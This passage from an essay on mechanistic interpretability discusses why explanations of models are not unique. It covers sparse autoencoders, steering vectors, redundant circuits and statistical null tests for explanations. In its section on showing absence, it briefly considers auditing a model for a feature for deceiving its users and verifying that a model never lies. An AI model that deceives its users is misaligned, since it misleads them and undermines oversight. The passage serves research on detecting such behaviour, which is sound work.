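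| Agreement with the top 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Top 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Five most important inputs: Jaccard index of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 data sets | 26 of 29 |
| Full ranking: Kendall's τ of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The single best tree was often enough to identify the leading inputs but rarely ranked the rest reliably. A hundred trees did much better, but the full ranking was still unreliable on 12 data sets. The threshold for the top five, an average Jaccard index of 0.8, is also less strict than it looks. Two lists of five that share four inputs have an index of 0.67, so the average can reach 0.8 when the lists are identical in only two fifths of the samples and share four inputs in the rest.

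The same number of trees can also cover very different ranges of loss. In one data set the 10,000th tree may be almost as good as the first, and in another it may be clearly worse. An analyst who wants to know what all good models have in common should therefore choose the acceptable loss first and then list all the trees that meet it. Leaving out one input at a time also underrates inputs that are near-copies of each other, as Donnelly and colleagues warned, and listing more trees doesn't fix that.

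## When is an explanation that is not unique good enough?

If every tree on a list of near-optimal trees gives the same answer to a question, the list can settle that question even when we don't know which tree is right. Similarly, any of the tied thermometer models will do for prediction as long as both thermometers work. Whether a tie matters therefore depends on how someone wants to use the explanation, and researchers disagree about what explanations are for.

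### Pragmatists, realists and pluralists

Paulo and Belrose conclude from their experiments that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of what the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes SAEs as a way to propose a useful coordinate system, whose scientific status researchers still have to test.

The realist view is that a network works in one particular way and that a good explanation describes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call the idealised version of this explanation the ur-explanation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs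 as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the network's at each layer. For example, a lookup table of XOR outputs is only behaviourally faithful to a network that computes XOR.

This makes faithfulness to a model well defined, but several explanations can still be equally faithful. The codes 2a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + √2·a₃ both reproduce the activation (2, 1) exactly, so we cannot tell by comparing activations whether the network combined "French" with "legal text" or with "contract". Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue separately that the ur-explanation is unique. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least approximately true. This argument gives a reason to think that successful explanations capture something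 real, but not a way to choose between two that succeed equally well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on its user. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly, and people have to choose how to measure precision.

Pluralists accept several explanations at once if each answers a different question. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) gives an example from the philosophy of language. If a word's meaning lies in its similarity to other words, two spaces with different numbers of dimensions can represent the same meanings. It is then pointless to ask which space has the right axes, although there is still a fact about which words are close together.

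According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, people may define the task and its questions as they like, but which explanations then score best is a matter of fact. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, asking fewer questions cannot break a tie, because every perfect explanation stays perfect and others may join it.

The paper replies to realists that even someone who believes in one true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out. In practice, the three positions differ less about how to test an explanation than about when to stop. Méloux and colleagues suggest that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but that understanding does. Ghosh and colleagues similarly conclude that how much training data an SAE needs depends on whether the goal is good reconstruction or repeatable features.

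### Prediction and steering

For prediction, rival models need to agree on the cases that matter, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that they do. Two credit models that are each right about 72 per cent of applicants could disagree about as many as 56 per cent of them, if they were never wrong about the same applicant. A bank that cares only about its total losses could use either model, but the choice could determine whether a particular applicant is accepted.

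Different ways of steering a model can also have the same effect on its output. To raise the output of the thermometer model with weights (1, 1) by 2, we can add 2 to the first reading, add 1 to each, or add 5 to the first and subtract 3 from the second. All three work equally well because they differ only by multiples of (1, −1), and adding such a multiple leaves the output unchanged. The success of the first method is therefore not evidence that the model relies only on the first thermometer.

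*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes the same argument for language models. A small steering vector v changes the output by about Jv, where J contains the derivative of every output with respect to every activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The proof treats J as fixed, but J changes from prompt to prompt. If one prompt makes the network insensitive only to (1, 0) and another only to (0, 1), then adding any nonzero vector to v changes its effect on at least one of the two prompts.

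Venkatesh and Kurapath ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including formality and sentiment. For each trait, they subtracted the average activation on 50 prompts low in the trait from the average on 50 matching prompts high in it. They then steered with this vector, with and without an added random perpendicular vector, and had classifiers score the outputs. In the main test, the average difference between the two sets of scores was 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. In a later test on different kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance, but they divide the difference by the standard deviation, so higher variance alone would make the result smaller.

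The raw outputs also changed much more than the trait scores did. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector shifted the scores for the next token 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering itself did. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this shift was smaller than the one from replacing the steering vector with a random one. But geometry predicts this even for a network that is equally sensitive to every direction. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activation by 1, while replacing a vector of length 1 with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it by √2, so the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. Llama's lower ratios are better evidence that some directions matter less.

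Many vectors may make a text equally formal but differ in their other effects on it. Someone who wants formal text can pick the vector with the fewest side effects and doesn't need to know whether it is the model's own "formality direction".

A feature that reappears in every training run may still be a poor choice for steering. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed single SAE features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the output scores changed. Few features had a consistent effect, and one task shows why. The model sees a random sequence of words followed by "enlarged", then sees the sequence again and has to repeat "enlarged". Removing a feature that supports copying would make "enlarged" less likely in this prompt and a different word less likely in the next. They selected only four or five features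 per SAE for this task, but the pattern was similar for other tasks that depend on rules given in the prompt. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had more structured effects, though usually along several directions.

### Removing a behaviour

Someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about every circuit that can produce it, but not which one is "real". In the hand-built XOR network, deleting {h₁, h₂} changes nothing, because {h₃, h₄} still computes XOR. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and cites evidence that language models also have redundant pathways that compensate when researchers disable a component.

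A successful test on ordinary prompts would not be enough here either, because a backup circuit might be active only on unusual ones. Finding more circuits is useful for this purpose even if nobody ranks them.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Some researchers hoped that SAEs would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose note that this hope assumes a single objective list exists. The list would also have to be complete, but each of their training runs missed interpretable features that other runs found.

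A search can give strong evidence that a model has a feature when it finds one, but only weak evidence that the model lacks it when it doesn't. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a feature for deceiving its users. The search method finds such a feature 30 per cent of the time if it exists and reports one by mistake 1 per cent of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability that the feature exists from 50 to 97 per cent, while a negative result lowers it only to 41 per cent.

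More training runs help if each has an independent chance of finding the feature. Four runs that each find it 75 per cent of the time would all miss it only 0.4 per cent of the time. If each run finds it only 5 per cent of the time, it would take 59 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. Both calculations are too optimistic if the training method systematically misses that kind of feature.

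In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues found such a pattern in artificial data. They generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When their frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to one in 316,000, TopK recovered 43 per cent and three other types only 7 to 9 per cent. The SAEs still explained 71 per cent of the variance. Almost all the features they found were among the most common, so an auditor using them would be least likely to find a rare, dangerous feature.

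The size of the dictionary also affects what an audit can find. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one. Lin and Liu also warn against concluding too much from a removal that has no effect, because the model may represent the property in many places.

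An auditor can make a negative result more informative by measuring how often the method finds a property known to be there, such as one trained into a copy of the model. The planted property should be about as rare as the one in question. Even then, the result covers only the model, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people usually deal with larger systems, which may also include tools, automated prompts or other models.

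### Telling real plurality from artefacts

A positive result is also weaker evidence if the method finds plausible features everywhere. If the auditor's false-positive rate were 20 per cent instead of 1, finding the feature would raise its probability to only 60 per cent.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. A language model then described a sample of features and used the descriptions to judge where each feature was active. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the random and trained versions. The gap was wider for the smallest models. In a control that gave every occurrence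 of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the features came from regularities in the text, which a random network can pass on. If the inputs are sparse sums x = Dz, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse code z and a new dictionary WD. An SAE could recover z correctly without finding anything that the network had learned to compute. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. They also found a measure that distinguished the two cases. Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

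Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the SAE. Their best-performing baseline, which nearly matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability and editing, still left a lot of room for learning. Each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it could reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was also free to learn.

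Stricter baselines did worse:

| | Variance explained | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The two columns come from different types of SAE.) With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of the features had an interpretability score above 0.7, so training does contribute something. But a score of 0.6 for editing is hard to interpret without knowing that random directions can reach it. Finding a single feature that matches a concept is hard to interpret for the same reason, because with more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

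Disagreement between runs can also be an artefact. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in some models a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction. Each run reconstructs that direction from a different set of features, and those features dominate any ranking by importance. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

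The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that matched from 4-39.5 per cent to 73-99.5 per cent. The new SAEs also disturbed the language model up to 44 per cent less. Most of the disagreement about important features in these models was therefore avoidable. The usual accuracy score would not have revealed the problem, because if 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along one direction, an SAE can miss a third of the rest and still explain about 99.97 per cent of the total.

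### Explanations as statistical inferences

Ties do the most harm in scientific discovery. A doctor can predict relapse with any of several equally accurate gene lists, but a drug developer needs to know which genes drive the tumour. For scientific claims like these, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, tested against a null hypothesis and reported with its uncertainty.

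The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5 per cent threshold, 200 tests of noise produce about ten positive results. The paper shows the same effect in a language model with random weights, where some activations appeared to track whether a film review was positive.

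Researchers can easily build null hypotheses for a network by randomising its weights. Randomising all the weights tests whether a result depends on training at all, while randomising one block tests whether it depends on what that block learned. To get a p-value, they can compare the trained network with B randomised versions. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get just below 0.05.

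Both {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} would beat a random network, so that test can't decide between them. The paper therefore also asks researchers to report every explanation that the evidence leaves open. For the two identical thermometers, they would report that the weights sum to 2, rather than any one pair of weights. The proposal also distinguishes this ambiguity from cases where every permitted explanation fits poorly and cases where researchers measure something other than what the claim is about. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

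Lin and Liu make the more modest request that papers state their assumptions. A paper that makes a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim and list the assumptions in a numbered section. It should give a test for each main assumption or say what evidence would count against it. It should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

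Their evidence that papers don't already do this is limited. Two people classified 30 papers and recorded no dedicated section on identification assumptions, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear. In a smaller audit, one person also searched the main texts of ten papers and found no such section, although six discussed some assumptions. In the larger audit, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers offered a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, depending on how disagreements between the two readers were resolved. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures are not estimates for the whole field.

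The case for disclosing assumptions doesn't depend on the audit, because stating an assumption can change what a result means. Suppose someone reports that the XOR network works by using {h₁, h₂}. One assumption behind this claim is that the circuit contains every route by which the network computes XOR. That assumption is false, because the network still computes XOR without the circuit, so the most one can claim is that {h₁, h₂} is sufficient to compute XOR. This is true, and it is also true of {h₃, h₄}.
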